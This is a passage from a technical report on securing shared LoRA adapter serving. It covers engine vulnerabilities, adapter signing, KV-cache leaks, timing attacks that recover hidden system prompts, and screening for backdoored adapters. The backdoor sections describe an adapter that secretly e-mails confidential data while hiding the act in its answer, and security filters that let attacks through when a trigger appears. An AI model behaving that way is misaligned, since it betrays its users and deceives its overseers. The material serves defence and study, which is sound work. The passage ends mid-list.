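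The other adapter-specific flaws affect availability. GitLab's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) describes a flaw in SGLang's adapter manager that lets a remote caller trigger a failed internal check and deny service to others. It rates the severity as low, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-10300* found no evidence of real attacks as of 29 October 2026. Vulners' *CVE-2025-71379* describes text-matching patterns in vLLM, including one in its adapter code, that could take extremely long on certain inputs. This flaw affects vLLM versions between 0.6.3 and 0.9.0.

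Flaws in general model loading and authentication also matter for adapter serving. The Nixpkgs Security Tracker describes how vLLM could run Python code from a model's repository at start-up even when the operator had not agreed to trust such code. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) records a way to bypass vLLM's API key, which also guards the adapter-loading endpoints. Servers behind a standards-compliant proxy such as nginx were not affected, according to Corgea's *vLLM*. The CVE Program's *Artifact Pin Decay in vLLM allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* (2026) describes how vLLM could take some of a model's code, settings or weights from a revision other than the one the operator had specified.

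| Flaw | Affected versions | Consequence | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang: loading an adapter from request data | Up to 0.5.15 | Outsiders can run commands on the server | None on 30 July 2026 | CERT/CC, Enginsight |
| SGLang: updating weights from a file | Up to 0.5.15 | Outsiders can run commands on the server | None on 30 July 2026 | CERT/CC, INCIBE |
| SGLang: adapter manager | Up to 0.5.10.post1 | Denial of service | None listed on 29 October 2026 | GitLab, OffSeq |
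| vLLM: code in a model repository | 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.14.0 | The repository's author can run code on the server | 0.14.0 | Nixpkgs Security Tracker |
| vLLM: API key bypass | 0.3.0 up to, but not including, 0.22.0 | Callers can use the API without a key | 0.22.0 | CVE Program |
| vLLM: revision pinning | Before 0.22.0 | The server may use files that nobody reviewed | 0.22.0 | CVE Program |

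Installing the latest engine doesn't always remove a vulnerability. GitLab's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025) describes an earlier vLLM fix for malicious model files that had no effect with versions of PyTorch, the underlying software library, older than 2.6.0. SGLang had a similar flaw in another weight-update endpoint, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-10164* (2025). I would therefore keep these endpoints off any network that tenants can reach, even if a patch exists.

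### Approving revisions instead of names

A revision is one exact, unchanging version of an adapter. Tests and approvals should apply to specific revisions rather than to an adapter's name, particularly on platforms that produce adapters continuously. A training process that exports a new version every ten minutes makes 144 a day. If the provider tests the first version and approves the adapter by name, the approval also covers the other 143, and the test is weak evidence of how they behave.

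Automatic tests could keep up with this pace. At one minute per test, the optimistic figure used earlier, a day's 144 revisions take less than two and a half hours on one GPU. If the server combines adapters in pairs and holds 19 others, each revision needs 19 more tests. That makes 2,880 tests a day, or 48 GPU-hours. A provider can afford that much computing, but that is far too many tests for human reviewers.

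*MinT* (2026) describes a platform where evaluation, live serving and recovery all refer to the same fixed revision. The platform can trace a result to the revision that produced it. Its catalogue test covered a million revisions, though Kliukovkin notes that only 64 of them were warmed up in the serving tests.

A server can recognise a revision by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing even one weight gives a different hash. Aharon and colleagues listed a fingerprint of 16 hexadecimal digits (64 bits) beside each adapter's name. That is long enough to catch mix-ups, but protecting against a hostile supplier requires a longer one. The supplier needs about 2^(n/2) attempts to make a harmless file and a harmful file with the same n-bit hash. This is feasible on ordinary hardware for 64 bits, which takes 4.3 billion attempts, but not for 256 bits,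 which takes about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

An adapter's hash has to cover its settings as well as its weights. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) uses adapters whose strength is λ = α/r, where r is the rank and α is a setting. With r = 16 and α = 32, the strength is 2. If someone changes α to 320, the strength becomes 20, but the weight file's hash stays the same.

Signing adds proof of who approved the files. *BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in the memory components of language models, includes a checker whose design would also suit adapters:

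1. The producer lists the hash of every file in an approved revision and signs the list.
2. Before loading, the server verifies the signature and computes the hashes again.
3. It rejects the revision if any file is missing, altered or extra.

In a test on a full production model, the checker accepted the original and rejected an altered copy, identifying exactly the six blocks of weights that the attack had changed.

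The server should load the same bytes it checked. If it checks a file and then opens it again, someone can swap the file in between. The loader in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* avoids this by keeping the verified bytes in memory and passing those to the engine. It also checks the matrices' names and shapes, the rank and the strength. These checks would catch some mistakes that a hash cannot, such as an approved adapter attached to the wrong model.

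An adapter with a valid signature can still be unsafe. *BadEngram* points out that signature checks miss files that were malicious when the producer signed them, a compromised signing system, and changes made after loading. A supplier's signature shows where the adapter came from, so the provider should add its own signature only after testing how the adapter behaves. Every in-place replacement needs the same check as a first load.

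If a new revision turns out to be faulty, the provider can roll back by pointing the adapter's name at the previous revision, provided it has kept the files. But an old revision's signature stays valid even if the provider withdrew that revision as unsafe. Besides checking signatures, the server therefore needs to check a list of withdrawn revisions. Otherwise, anyone who can order a rollback can restore one.

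## What can one tenant learn about or take from another?

Even when a server loads the approved revision of a tenant's adapter, the answer can depend partly on another tenant's adapter if the server reuses KV cache entries that the other adapter produced.

Suppose the bank's and the clinic's prompts both start with the same 300 tokens of provider-written instructions. Under the base model, one cached number would be 1.0. The bank's adapter adds 0.3 and the clinic's subtracts 0.2, so the clinic's requests need 0.8. If the bank's request runs first and the cache matches entries by text alone, the clinic's request gets 1.3 instead. The same happens throughout the 300 tokens, so the model answers the clinic's request using values computed with the bank's adapter, and the server reports no error.

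To prevent this, the key used to look up a cache entry (unrelated to attention keys) has to identify the adapter and its revision as well as the text.

### Lookup keys that leave out the adapter

vLLM's *prefix caching* keeps adapters apart within a single server, but providers with many servers often add a second cache that all of them can use, and the software connecting the two can lose that information. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, audited three such connectors for vLLM. All three build the lookup key from the text and a few general facts about the model, and none of them receives the adapter's identity.

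Developers have known about the problem for some time. The same paper cites a vLLM issue that describes it. It also cites a proposal for adapter-aware keys in LMCache, one of the shared caches, which was closed as "not planned". One deployment guide tells operators to start a new namespace in the store whenever they change adapters.

To measure the damage, Song, Cao and colleagues trained two adapters to label reviews in opposite ways. The adapter with inverted labels followed its rule on 94% of 100 short reviews when it used its own cache entries, but on only 64% when it used the other adapter's. In a related test, accuracy fell from 92% to 76% when the cache entries for just the first quarter of the prompt came from the other adapter, and borrowing more made little further difference.

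Opposite labels are close to a worst case, but less extreme adapters also interfered with each other. With one adapter trained for English and another for French, 25 of 30 answers changed.

SGLang 0.5.20 separates adapters by name and file path. When the researchers replaced an adapter's weights in place, the new revision received the old one's cached entries for all 5,376 tokens of the shared text. An in-place update can therefore mix two revisions, at least in that version.

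How often a server reuses the wrong cache entries depends on routing. In a test with four servers, two of which ran the base model at lower numerical precision, 10% of requests reused entries from the wrong kind of server when a load balancer spread the traffic. Almost none did when requests with the same opening always went to the same server. A newly started server is the most exposed because its own cache is empty, so it checks the shared cache for every request.

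Adding the missing information to the lookup key stopped the wrong reuse in every case tested and changed response times by at most 0.34 milliseconds. It takes more storage because the cache must now keep separate entries for each configuration. In one test with four configurations, the cache grew from 214 to 856 megabytes. The fix for SGLang identifies an adapter by a fingerprint of its contents, but the fix for vLLM uses the adapter's name, so a provider using vLLM would still need to give every revision a new name.

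### Reusing a cache across adapters on purpose

Some developers want adapters to share cache entries because several adapters often process the same long document. Rajput (2026) measured the downsides of this in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*. The base model, Qwen3-1.7B, processes the prompt without an adapter. The adapter is then applied only to the last token of the prompt and while generating the answer.

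With a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, the first token of the answer arrived after 30 milliseconds instead of 486. That excludes the 417 milliseconds the base model needs to read the prompt once. For a single adapter the total is 447 milliseconds, which saves almost nothing. For five adapters, it is

417 + 5 × 30 = 567 milliseconds

compared with 2,430 if each reads the prompt itself. The method saved no memory through sharing, because the implementation copied the entries for each adapter.

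Accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 54.4% to 49.8%, a loss of 4.6 points (95% interval 0.4 to 8.8). A second adapter, trained from a different random start, lost only 0.8 points. On questions about supplied documents, the score fell by 6.6 points at 2,000 tokens and 4.5 at 8,000, but did not fall at 700. The loss is probably real for long documents, though its size is uncertain. Rajput did not test refusals. An adapter that has learned to recognise dangerous requests might do worse when the base model processes the request in its place, so a provider should test refusals before reusing a cache this way.

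Some methods share the cache more carefully. *LRAgent* (2026) stores the base model's part of the cache once and each adapter's part separately, in a compact form. This is still an approximation, because the adapters also change the inputs to later layers. An "activated" LoRA instead stays off until a particular sequence of tokens appears. The base model alone processes everything before that point, so any such adapter can reuse that part of the cache exactly. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model* (2025) describes an extension of vLLM that supports this reuse.

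### What response times give away

A cache can leak information through response times even when its results are correct. A server answers sooner if it has already processed the opening of a prompt, so a user who submits a guess and times the response can learn whether somebody else recently sent the same text.

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, demonstrated this with only an ordinary user's access. Their attack detected whether a single token was in the cache with 99% accuracy. It recovered hidden system prompts token by token with an average accuracy of 89%, using about 111 requests per token. At that rate, a 200-token prompt takes about 22,000 requests, which is a lot but still feasible for a valuable prompt. The researchers reported the problem to engine developers and the major AI companies in September 2024.

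Commercial services now generally limit cache sharing to one customer. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI separates caches by organisation, Anthropic by workspace and Amazon Bedrock by account. vLLM shares its cache by default but accepts a salt, an extra value that becomes part of the lookup key, so requests with different salts never match.

Adapters provide some of this separation as a side effect. If the cache lookup key includes the adapter, requests that use the bank's adapter can't match text processed by the clinic's. The leak remains between tenants who use the same public adapter or the plain base model, and between the bank's own customers, who all share one adapter and probably one account. Letting adapters reuse the base model's cache would reopen the leak between all tenants.

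Salts can also get lost on the way to a shared cache. Song, Cao and colleagues audited three connectors, and none of them passes the salt on. An attacker on another server could therefore pick out the victim's prompt from 100 candidates 93% of the time, even though the victim had used a salt.

| What the lookup key covers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Text | One adapter's entries can serve another adapter's requests |
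| Text and adapter name | After an in-place update, old entries can serve the new revision |
| Text and a fingerprint of the adapter's contents | Tenants who use the same adapter can time each other's prompts |
| Text, fingerprint and a salt for each tenant | Users within one tenant can still time each other's prompts |

### Can a provider share the cache and hide it?

Separate caches repeat work when many users send the same text, so researchers have looked for defences that keep some of the sharing. CacheSolidarity records which user created each cache entry. When a second user's text matches part of the first user's, the system flags the point where the match ends. After that, users can reuse the shared text up to the flag, but beyond it they can reuse only their own. For example, a bank's customers could share the standard instructions while the account details that follow stay private.

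Compared with giving every user a separate cache, the system allowed up to 70% more reuse and cut response times by up to 30%. Pennas and colleagues acknowledge two gaps. The system can't protect a secret in the first cache entry, a case they found in 0.01% to 1.35% of prompts, depending on the dataset. It also can't stop an attacker whose first guess is right, which would expose 1.5% to 5%.

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the cache fully shared and delays answers instead. The system counts how many different continuations a user tries after a sensitive opening. By default, the first gets a normal response. If another follows quickly, the system delays every answer under that opening so that it takes about as long as an uncached request would. The GPU does other work during the delay.

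On a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the delays cut the success rate of the attack by Song, Pang and colleagues from 92.4% to 0.2%. On Llama-3-8B, an ordinary first visitor waited 150 milliseconds for the first token, while a user under suspicion waited 418 milliseconds. At high load, the server completed about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches.

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) weakens these results by showing that delaying only the request that matched doesn't prevent the attack. When a request skips work, every request queued behind it moves forward, and an attacker can time those requests instead. On an idle vLLM server, skipping 1,024 tokens of work made each of 16 later requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

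The attack's advantage is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the chance of answering "cached" when it isn't, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. On one server running at up to half its capacity, a single attempt scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Against CacheSolidarity, the attack scored about 0.98 on the first match. The flags leaked too, because their position affects how much of a later request the server can reuse.

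CacheSolidarity has a further weakness on a busy server. It is designed to switch its protection off when cached and uncached requests take similar times, on the assumption that nobody can then tell them apart. But at a quarter to half of capacity, a matching request's own response time revealed almost nothing about a 1,024-token text, while the requests around it still gave the answer away. The switch could therefore turn the protection off while the leak is open. (This part is an inference. The switch was missing from the public code, so Sun and Xiao tested with the protection always on.)

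Nobody has tested Mirage against this attack, but it seems exposed because it deliberately leaves the GPU free to serve the next request early. It is also designed to answer the first guess at normal speed. That matters little when an attacker is reconstructing an unknown prompt piece by piece, but it matters more when the attacker already has a complete document and only wants to know whether somebody used it.

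Sun and Xiao demonstrated only this second kind of attack, and on their own servers rather than a commercial service. A positive answer can also be wrong. They report a false-alarm rate below 0.61%, so if one candidate in 100 is in the cache, a positive answer is right at least 62% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is, that minimum drops to 14%.

Random delays are a poor remedy, because they had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response to bring the advantage down to 0.1 on an idle server. No engineering can prevent some leakage if one tenant's text speeds up another's answers, because the second tenant can notice the speedup. The paper proves that with no leakage, tenants gain nothing from each other's cached text and only the provider benefits. It recommends a separate salt for each group of people who trust one another. The bank would have to supply those salts itself, because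 the provider sees one account and can't tell the bank's customers apart.

### Can timing show which adapters are in use?

The same reasoning should apply to adapters. A request for an adapter that is already loaded can start at once, while a request for any other has to wait for it to load. A fast answer would suggest that somebody had used the adapter recently. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this, so it is a deduction from how the engines work.

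The timing signal would depend on where the adapter was loaded from. Copying an adapter from main memory took about 2 milliseconds in Chen and colleagues' system, which would be hard to detect over a network. Reading a median public adapter of 160 mebibytes from storage at one gigabyte per second would take about 170 milliseconds, which is easy to detect.

This tells an outsider much less than seeing a prompt would, but it could still matter if the adapter's name reveals its purpose, for example if a law firm has one for a particular merger. Timing the adapter directly requires permission to request it, so checking who may use each adapter would block the simplest version of the attack. But a tenant could also notice that its own adapter needed reloading sooner than usual, which would show that other tenants had been busy, though not which ones.

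### When there are more active adapters than slots

Loading delays are a bigger problem for availability than for privacy. *CLIMB* describes a "residency cliff". Most GPU memory goes to the KV cache, which leaves room for only a few resident adapters. Once tenants are actively using more adapters than fit, fetching each missing one stalls work for everyone, and the longest waits can grow out of control instead of rising gradually.

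Suppose a server has eight slots and always evicts the least recently used adapter, as vLLM does. If requests rotate through eight adapters, all of them stay loaded. Adding a ninth raises the share of requests that wait for a fetch from 0% to 100%, because the server always evicts the adapter that the next request needs. If ten requests arrive each second and each one stalls the server for 0.1 seconds, the stalls take up all the available time and the queue keeps growing. If requests instead choose randomly among nine equally popular adapters, only about one request in nine would miss.

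One tenant can cause this alone, without sending unusually many requests. If five tenants use one adapter each, a sixth can use three before the eight slots run out. If it uses a fourth, performance drops sharply for everyone. It might do so out of malice, or because it has trained a separate adapter for each of its departments.

CLIMB puts a controller in front of the engine to hold requests for adapters that aren't loaded, so they can't stall other requests. Priority customers go first, and the remaining adapters take turns. In a test designed to trigger the cliff, the slowest 1% of priority requests waited at least 38.7 seconds for a first token without the controller. The controller cut that to 13.1 seconds without reducing the number of requests served. Nearly all the remaining wait was in the queue, since the engine took about 0.13 seconds. Queueing limits the damage but doesn't add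 capacity, and 13 seconds is still a long wait for a priority customer.

Taking turns by adapter also favours tenants with more adapters. If one tenant has nine waiting adapters and three others have one each, the large tenant gets nine turns in every twelve. Rotating among tenants first, and then among each tenant's adapters, would be fairer. A provider could also set quotas. With eight slots and four tenants, limiting each tenant to two resident adapters guarantees that no tenant can evict another's, but it leaves a slot empty whenever a tenant needs only one. Reserving slots this way would also hide most of the reloading signal described above.

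Other measures help a little. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) calculates the smallest adapter cache that lets a chosen share of requests start immediately. The calculation assumes steady demand, so it would no longer hold if a tenant suddenly activated many adapters. Sheng and colleagues drop requests that the server can't answer in time, but without limits per tenant, the dropped requests may belong to tenants who didn't cause the overload. Jaiswal and colleagues spread adapters over several servers according to demand and size, which can also keep a rush on a few adapters from slowing every server.

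More adapters would fit in memory if they were smaller. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) cautions against shrinking them by extracting a common set of components from all the tenants' adapters. Those adapters are private, so pooling their components may raise isolation concerns.

### Trusted hardware

The measures so far assume that tenants trust the provider, but a company with a valuable adapter may not want the provider to see it. Intel TDX is a processor feature that creates a "trust domain", a virtual machine whose memory the operator of the host computer can't read. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* uses a trust domain to run one organisation's adapter on another's confidential text.

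Before sending anything secret, the adapter's owner and the client each check signed evidence of which hardware and software is running. The owner then sends the key that decrypts the adapter, and the client sends its prompts. The client never receives the weights, the owner never sees the prompts, and the cloud operator sees neither. The check is strict enough that the owner's side refused to release the key after an automatic update changed three entries in the start-up configuration.

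The operator can still observe timing, the number of network packets and some patterns of memory use, and researchers have published attacks on TDX that count or step through a program's instructions. The signed evidence identifies an adapter but, like a supplier's signature, doesn't show that it is safe. The hardware also doesn't stop a client from collecting thousands of answers and training an imitation on them.

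The design avoids leaks between tenants mainly by giving each tenant a separate trust domain with its own copy of the base model and one adapter. With an 8-billion-weight model, the virtual machine used 29.3 gibibytes of memory, so fifty tenants would need nearly 1,500 gibibytes. This loses the memory saving that made adapters attractive. Batching several adapters in one domain would require separate encryption keys and KV caches for each tenant. The paper also describes LoRATEE, which keeps the adapters in protected memory and runs the base model's large matrix operations on an ordinary GPU. The GPU is outside the protected area, so prompts would need some other protection there.

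The protection itself adds little delay. Requests took about 6% longer with the smallest model and around a quarter of a second longer with the larger ones. Running on a processor instead of a GPU is much slower. The 8-billion-weight model produced 2 tokens per second inside the trust domain, compared with 72 on an Nvidia H20 GPU with its own confidential mode switched on. An average answer took 15.1 seconds on the processor and 0.4 on the GPU. The processor's speed is tolerable for drafting minutes overnight but not for the clinic's chat window. The GPU test covered only text generation, so the full arrangement, in which both sides check the system before releasing their secrets, has not yet run at that speed.

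## What can be checked before an adapter is admitted?

Trusted hardware and a good cache key don't protect against a bad adapter. The provider's best chance to catch one is before the first request. The checks range from reading a settings file to running the model thousands of times on test prompts, so it makes sense to start with the quickest.

### Does the adapter fit?

An adapter made for one base model loads without an error on any other model whose matrices have the same shape, even though its changes were trained for different weights. To prevent this, Aharon and colleagues require the base model named in the adapter's settings file to match the one on the server exactly, so an adapter for Llama 3 is rejected on a server running Llama 3.1.

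Their second check tests whether the adapter changes anything. It computes one norm, or overall size, for all the corrections BA together, including the scaling constant, and an adapter fails if the result is below 1.0. The exact threshold hardly mattered in their Llama 3.1 set, where one faulty adapter scored 0.02 and the four sound ones scored between 1.07 and 16.6.

The other faulty adapter's hub page listed it as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its settings file named Llama 3. Aharon and colleagues measured the damage by adding several adapters to the base model at full strength and testing it on grade-school maths.

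| Adapters added to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| Four sound adapters | 61.5% |
| Four sound adapters and the one with no effect | 61.2% |
| Four sound adapters and the one for the wrong base model | 38.1% |
| Two sound adapters and both faulty ones | 49.1% |

The last row shows the set that Aharon and colleagues had before the audit. With that set, they would have measured a loss of almost 22 percentage points from combining adapters, instead of 9. Nearly all of the inflation of about 10 points that they report therefore came from one file made for the wrong model.

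Such files are easy to download. Of 80 adapters that the researchers drew at random from hub search results for two base models, 62 loaded and only six passed both checks. Most of the failures named a different base model and may work well on it, so they aren't necessarily broken, but they show that search listings are an unreliable way to choose an adapter.

A quick trial run can't replace the first check. On ten short prompts, the adapter with no effect was easy to spot because it never changed the most likely next word. But the adapter for the wrong base model shifted the predictions about as much as the sound adapters did. The provider therefore depends on the settings file, which the supplier writes. Only a longer test of the adapter's advertised skill is likely to expose a false entry in that file.

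The provider can also ask who the supplier is. Red Hat (2026) recommends recording who trained an adapter, from which base model and on what data, and signing that record. The signed record gives the provider someone to contact if something goes wrong and a reason to refuse anonymous uploads.

### What a sound file can hide

*The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) demonstrates an adapter with nothing visibly wrong. It runs on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which serves as an assistant to a researcher at a drug company and can send e-mail. When confidential drug data comes up, the assistant e-mails it to an outside address, then gives a helpful answer that doesn't mention the e-mail. The e-mail tool was a dummy, so no data was sent.

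Red Hat reproduced this with a 35-megabyte adapter trained on 270 examples (about 200 by Kaplan's account). The assistant leaked the data on both confidential prompts and behaved normally on two others, one of which asked it to e-mail a colleague. The base model leaked nothing. Four prompts are a tiny test, but they show that such an adapter can exist.

The adapter matches its base model and clearly changes it, so it would probably pass both of the checks above. It would also do well on a pharmacology quiz. The trigger is a topic, so there is no secret phrase to search for. To catch the adapter, a tester would have to connect the e-mail tool, supply text that looks confidential and read the log of what the assistant sent.

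Kaplan concludes that only monitoring a model's actions can catch this kind of backdoor. His company, Origin, sells such monitoring software. Other researchers have had some success at finding backdoors before deployment, though none of them tested this adapter.

### Inspecting the weights

A provider can scan an adapter's weights without running any prompts, so it doesn't need to know a backdoor's trigger. The provider computes a few statistics from the matrices A and B and compares them with those of adapters known to be clean or backdoored.

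*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a backdoor links a trigger to a simple response, so it should push the correction BA mostly in one direction. If a rank-4 correction has singular values (stretching factors) of 2, 2, 2 and 2, the largest makes up 25% of the total. If the values are 5, 1, 1 and 1, it makes up 62.5%, so the effect is much more concentrated.

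Their detector uses five measures: that share, the largest singular value, the overall size of the correction, how evenly the singular values are spread, and how extreme the individual entries are. It computes them for each of the four attention matrices in one late layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a score between 0 and 1, then separates clean from backdoored adapters.

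In one study, researchers fitted a separate detector for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights. They trained each detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on another 50 of each. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

The result is strong, but the test was fairly easy. The backdoored test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the detector's training adapters, and the researchers assumed the attacker didn't know about the detector. The sample is also too small for a perfect score to rule out false alarms. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 6% would still pass 50 clean adapters in a row about 5% of the time.

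*PEFTGuard* (2024) is an earlier detector that also needs only the adapter's parameters. It came with PADBench, a collection of clean and backdoored adapters for testing such tools. The paper reports that the detector works on adapter types, ranks and attacks it wasn't trained on, and that it withstands several attempts to evade it. The paper doesn't claim that the detector works on new base models.

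### Why thresholds don't carry over

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tests a much simpler statistic. For each matrix that the adapter modifies, the provider computes

‖BA‖ / √(number of entries in BA)

which is the typical size of an entry. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B there are 196 such matrices, and the statistic is the standard deviation of the 196 results. It takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. In a test of 4 clean and 30 backdoored adapters, every backdoored one scored higher than every clean one.

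However, the lowest backdoored score was only 1% above the highest clean one, and all 34 adapters had the same task, rank and number of training steps. A longer training run or a different scaling constant could easily change a clean adapter's score by more than 1%.

The statistic did badly on other base models. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

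| Base model | Adapters tested (clean, backdoored) | Spread of the entry sizes | Average of the entry sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4, 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4, 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3, 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Randomness in training explains the failure on the 7B model. LoRA training starts from random numbers, so two adapters trained on identical data end up with different weights. On the 1.5B model, the backdoor raised the statistic by about four times the normal variation between clean adapters. On the 7B model, the increase was only a quarter of that variation, although the backdoor worked at least as well. The best of the 19 weight statistics in the study detected only 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters without a false alarm.

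On the Llama model, the average separated the two groups but the spread didn't, and a provider couldn't have known in advance which measure to use. Each group had only three adapters, so the perfect score may not hold with more adapters.

The right threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. A threshold set for rank-16 adapters on the 1.5B model missed all three backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. The settings file gives the rank, so a provider can keep a separate threshold for each rank. A provider with five base models and three common ranks would need 15 sets of reference adapters.

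The two lines of research also reached different conclusions about what a backdoor looks like. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the concentration of the singular values helped reveal backdoors, but on the 34 Qwen adapters, measures of concentration did little better than guessing. In the Qwen adapters, the backdoor depended mainly on the feed-forward matrices, which process each token after the attention step. When the researcher substituted a clean adapter's results for one type of feed-forward matrix in four layers, the backdoor's success rate fell from 73% to 3%. The same substitution for one type of attention matrix never brought it below 47%. The 20-number detector uses only attention matrices, so it might miss a backdoor of this kind. Both findings may be right for the adapters each study trained, which is a reason to distrust either detector on adapters from elsewhere.

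### Probing for unknown triggers

If the weights don't show whether an adapter has a backdoor, the provider can run it and look for inputs that change its behaviour. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* studies adapters used as security filters, which label prompts as attacks or as harmless. A backdoored filter labels attacks as harmless when the prompt contains a trigger. Testing on normal prompts wouldn't reveal this, since a filter with a fully working backdoor scored 94.8% on them and a clean one scored 95.7%.

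The probing method puts each of 21 openings in front of 60 known attacks, which takes 1,260 short runs per adapter, and records how often the filter misses the attacks with each opening. It then calculates the average miss rate over all openings and the gap between the highest rate and that average. If the filter misses 1% of attacks with each of 20 openings and 50% with the last one, the average is 3.3% and the gap is 46.7 percentage points. A gap of more than 2.5 points counted as suspicious.

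The main trigger cited a document from a numbered series of internet standards. When the probes included other documents from that series but not the exact trigger, the method caught all 30 backdoored adapters and passed all 4 clean ones. When the probes included nothing from the series, the gap caught 25 backdoored adapters and the average caught 26. The missed adapters had backdoors that worked only some of the time.

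Unlike the weight statistic, the probing threshold worked on other base models without adjustment. It flagged all six backdoored adapters tested on the 7B Qwen model and all three on the Llama model, and it passed the one clean adapter tested on each.

A second trigger, a longer phrase in ordinary words, was much harder to find because the filter responded only to close variants of it. When the probes contained none of these variants, the backdoored adapters had gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, and a clean one had a gap of 2.9. The average worked slightly better, with two of the three backdoored adapters clearly above its threshold. With a larger set of probes, the same clean adapter had a gap of 3.1, which would have been a false alarm under the original threshold. That threshold was based on only four clean adapters, and even a method that wrongly flagged half of all clean adapters would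 pass four in a row about 6% of the time.

Testers also can't easily guess which probes will work. After training on the same trigger, the Qwen filter reacted to almost any mention of the standards series, while the Llama filter reacted to the trigger's first word. A nonsense phrase that began with the same letters worked as a trigger on the two most strongly backdoored Llama filters 85% to 90% of the time.

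A filter with two possible answers is unusually easy to test because the tester knows exactly what counts as a failure. An assistant with tools can fail in many ways, and a probe reveals only the failures that someone thought to record.

### Can a provider repair a suspect adapter?

A provider might want to keep a useful adapter and remove only the backdoor. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to do this while the model runs, without changing any weights. They run harmful and harmless prompts through both the base model and the adapted model. For each model, they subtract the average internal state on the harmless prompts from the average on the harmful ones to get a "refusal direction". In their example on Llama 3.1, a clean adapter moved this direction moderately, and five backdoored adapters moved it much further.

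The patch then adjusts the internal state h in each of the last eight layers:

h + 1.1b + 0.6o

Here b is the base model's refusal direction, and o is the part of the adapted model's direction at right angles to b. Both have length 1. The patch adds the same correction to every request, with or without a trigger, and took less than 20 seconds to build for the models tested.

The table shows how often harmful requests containing the trigger succeeded before and after the patch, averaged over five kinds of backdoor.

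| Base model | Maths adapters | Common-sense adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.8% → 39.0% | 73.5% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.7% → 40.2% | 75.4% → 60.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.2% → 50.1% | 78.6% → 71.1% |

The patch lowered the accuracy of backdoored maths adapters by 1.4 to 2.3 points on average, and clean ones lost less than 2 points. A provider could therefore apply it to every adapter without first identifying the backdoored ones. The provider couldn't make the patch much stronger, though. The strongest setting tested cut one backdoor's success rate to 10% but lowered accuracy by about 5 points, and applying the patch to the middle layers removed both the backdoor and the maths ability.

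An attacker who prepares for the patch can weaken it. On Llama-3-8B, the patch normally cut attack success by 56% of its original value, but by only 22% when the adapters had been trained with the patch in mind. The patch targets refusal, so there is little reason to expect it to stop an adapter like Kaplan's, which leaks data in response to harmless requests. On a shared server, each adapter would need its own patch, and the engine would have to apply it only to the right tenant's tokens.

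The attack still succeeded on the patched models in 39% to 71% of cases. A provider with good evidence of a backdoor should reject the adapter.

### What a pass covers

A pass applies only to the configuration that the provider tested. Many servers round weights to a lower precision to save memory, which can change a model's safety behaviour, so the tests need to run at the precision the server will use. They also need to use the same base model version, system prompt and tools. For example, testing an assistant without an e-mail tool doesn't show how it would behave with one.

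A pass for one adapter also says nothing about a set, as Ding's colluding adapters showed.

Some backdoors may also be impossible to detect, even with better tools. Kaplan cites a 2022 result by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that some machine-learning models can contain backdoors that are undetectable even to someone with all the weights. The result isn't specific to language models, and it is unclear how far it applies to adapters.

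### Two hundred false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when malicious adapters are rare. Suppose suppliers upload 10,000 adapters, 10 of which are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious adapters and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. On average it produces

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct alarms
- 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8 false alarms

Only 4.5% of the alarms are correct. If a person spends an hour on each flagged adapter, the review takes more than five working weeks. If the provider rejects everything flagged, it turns away about 200 adapters from honest suppliers to stop nine or ten bad ones. These rates are assumptions, but they aren't pessimistic, because none of the studies above tested enough clean adapters on any one base model to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2%.

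A second detector with the same error rates helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Requiring both detectors to flag an adapter leaves 9 correct alarms and 4 false ones, but misses one of the ten malicious adapters. Accepting a flag from either detector catches nearly all ten but raises the false alarms to almost 400. Real detectors are unlikely to be fully independent. On the 34 Qwen adapters, the weight statistic and the probing gap tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

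## How can a provider limit which adapters run, and for whom?

Some bad adapters will pass every admission test, but a provider can limit how many people each one reaches. It can also stop tenants from using each other's private adapters. To do either, the server must remove every adapter the caller isn't allowed to use before the router scores any of them.

Suppose the clinic has three adapters, for appointments, billing and patient records, and a receptionist may use only the first two. For each request, the server should:

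1. Identify the caller from a signed credential that the prompt can't alter.
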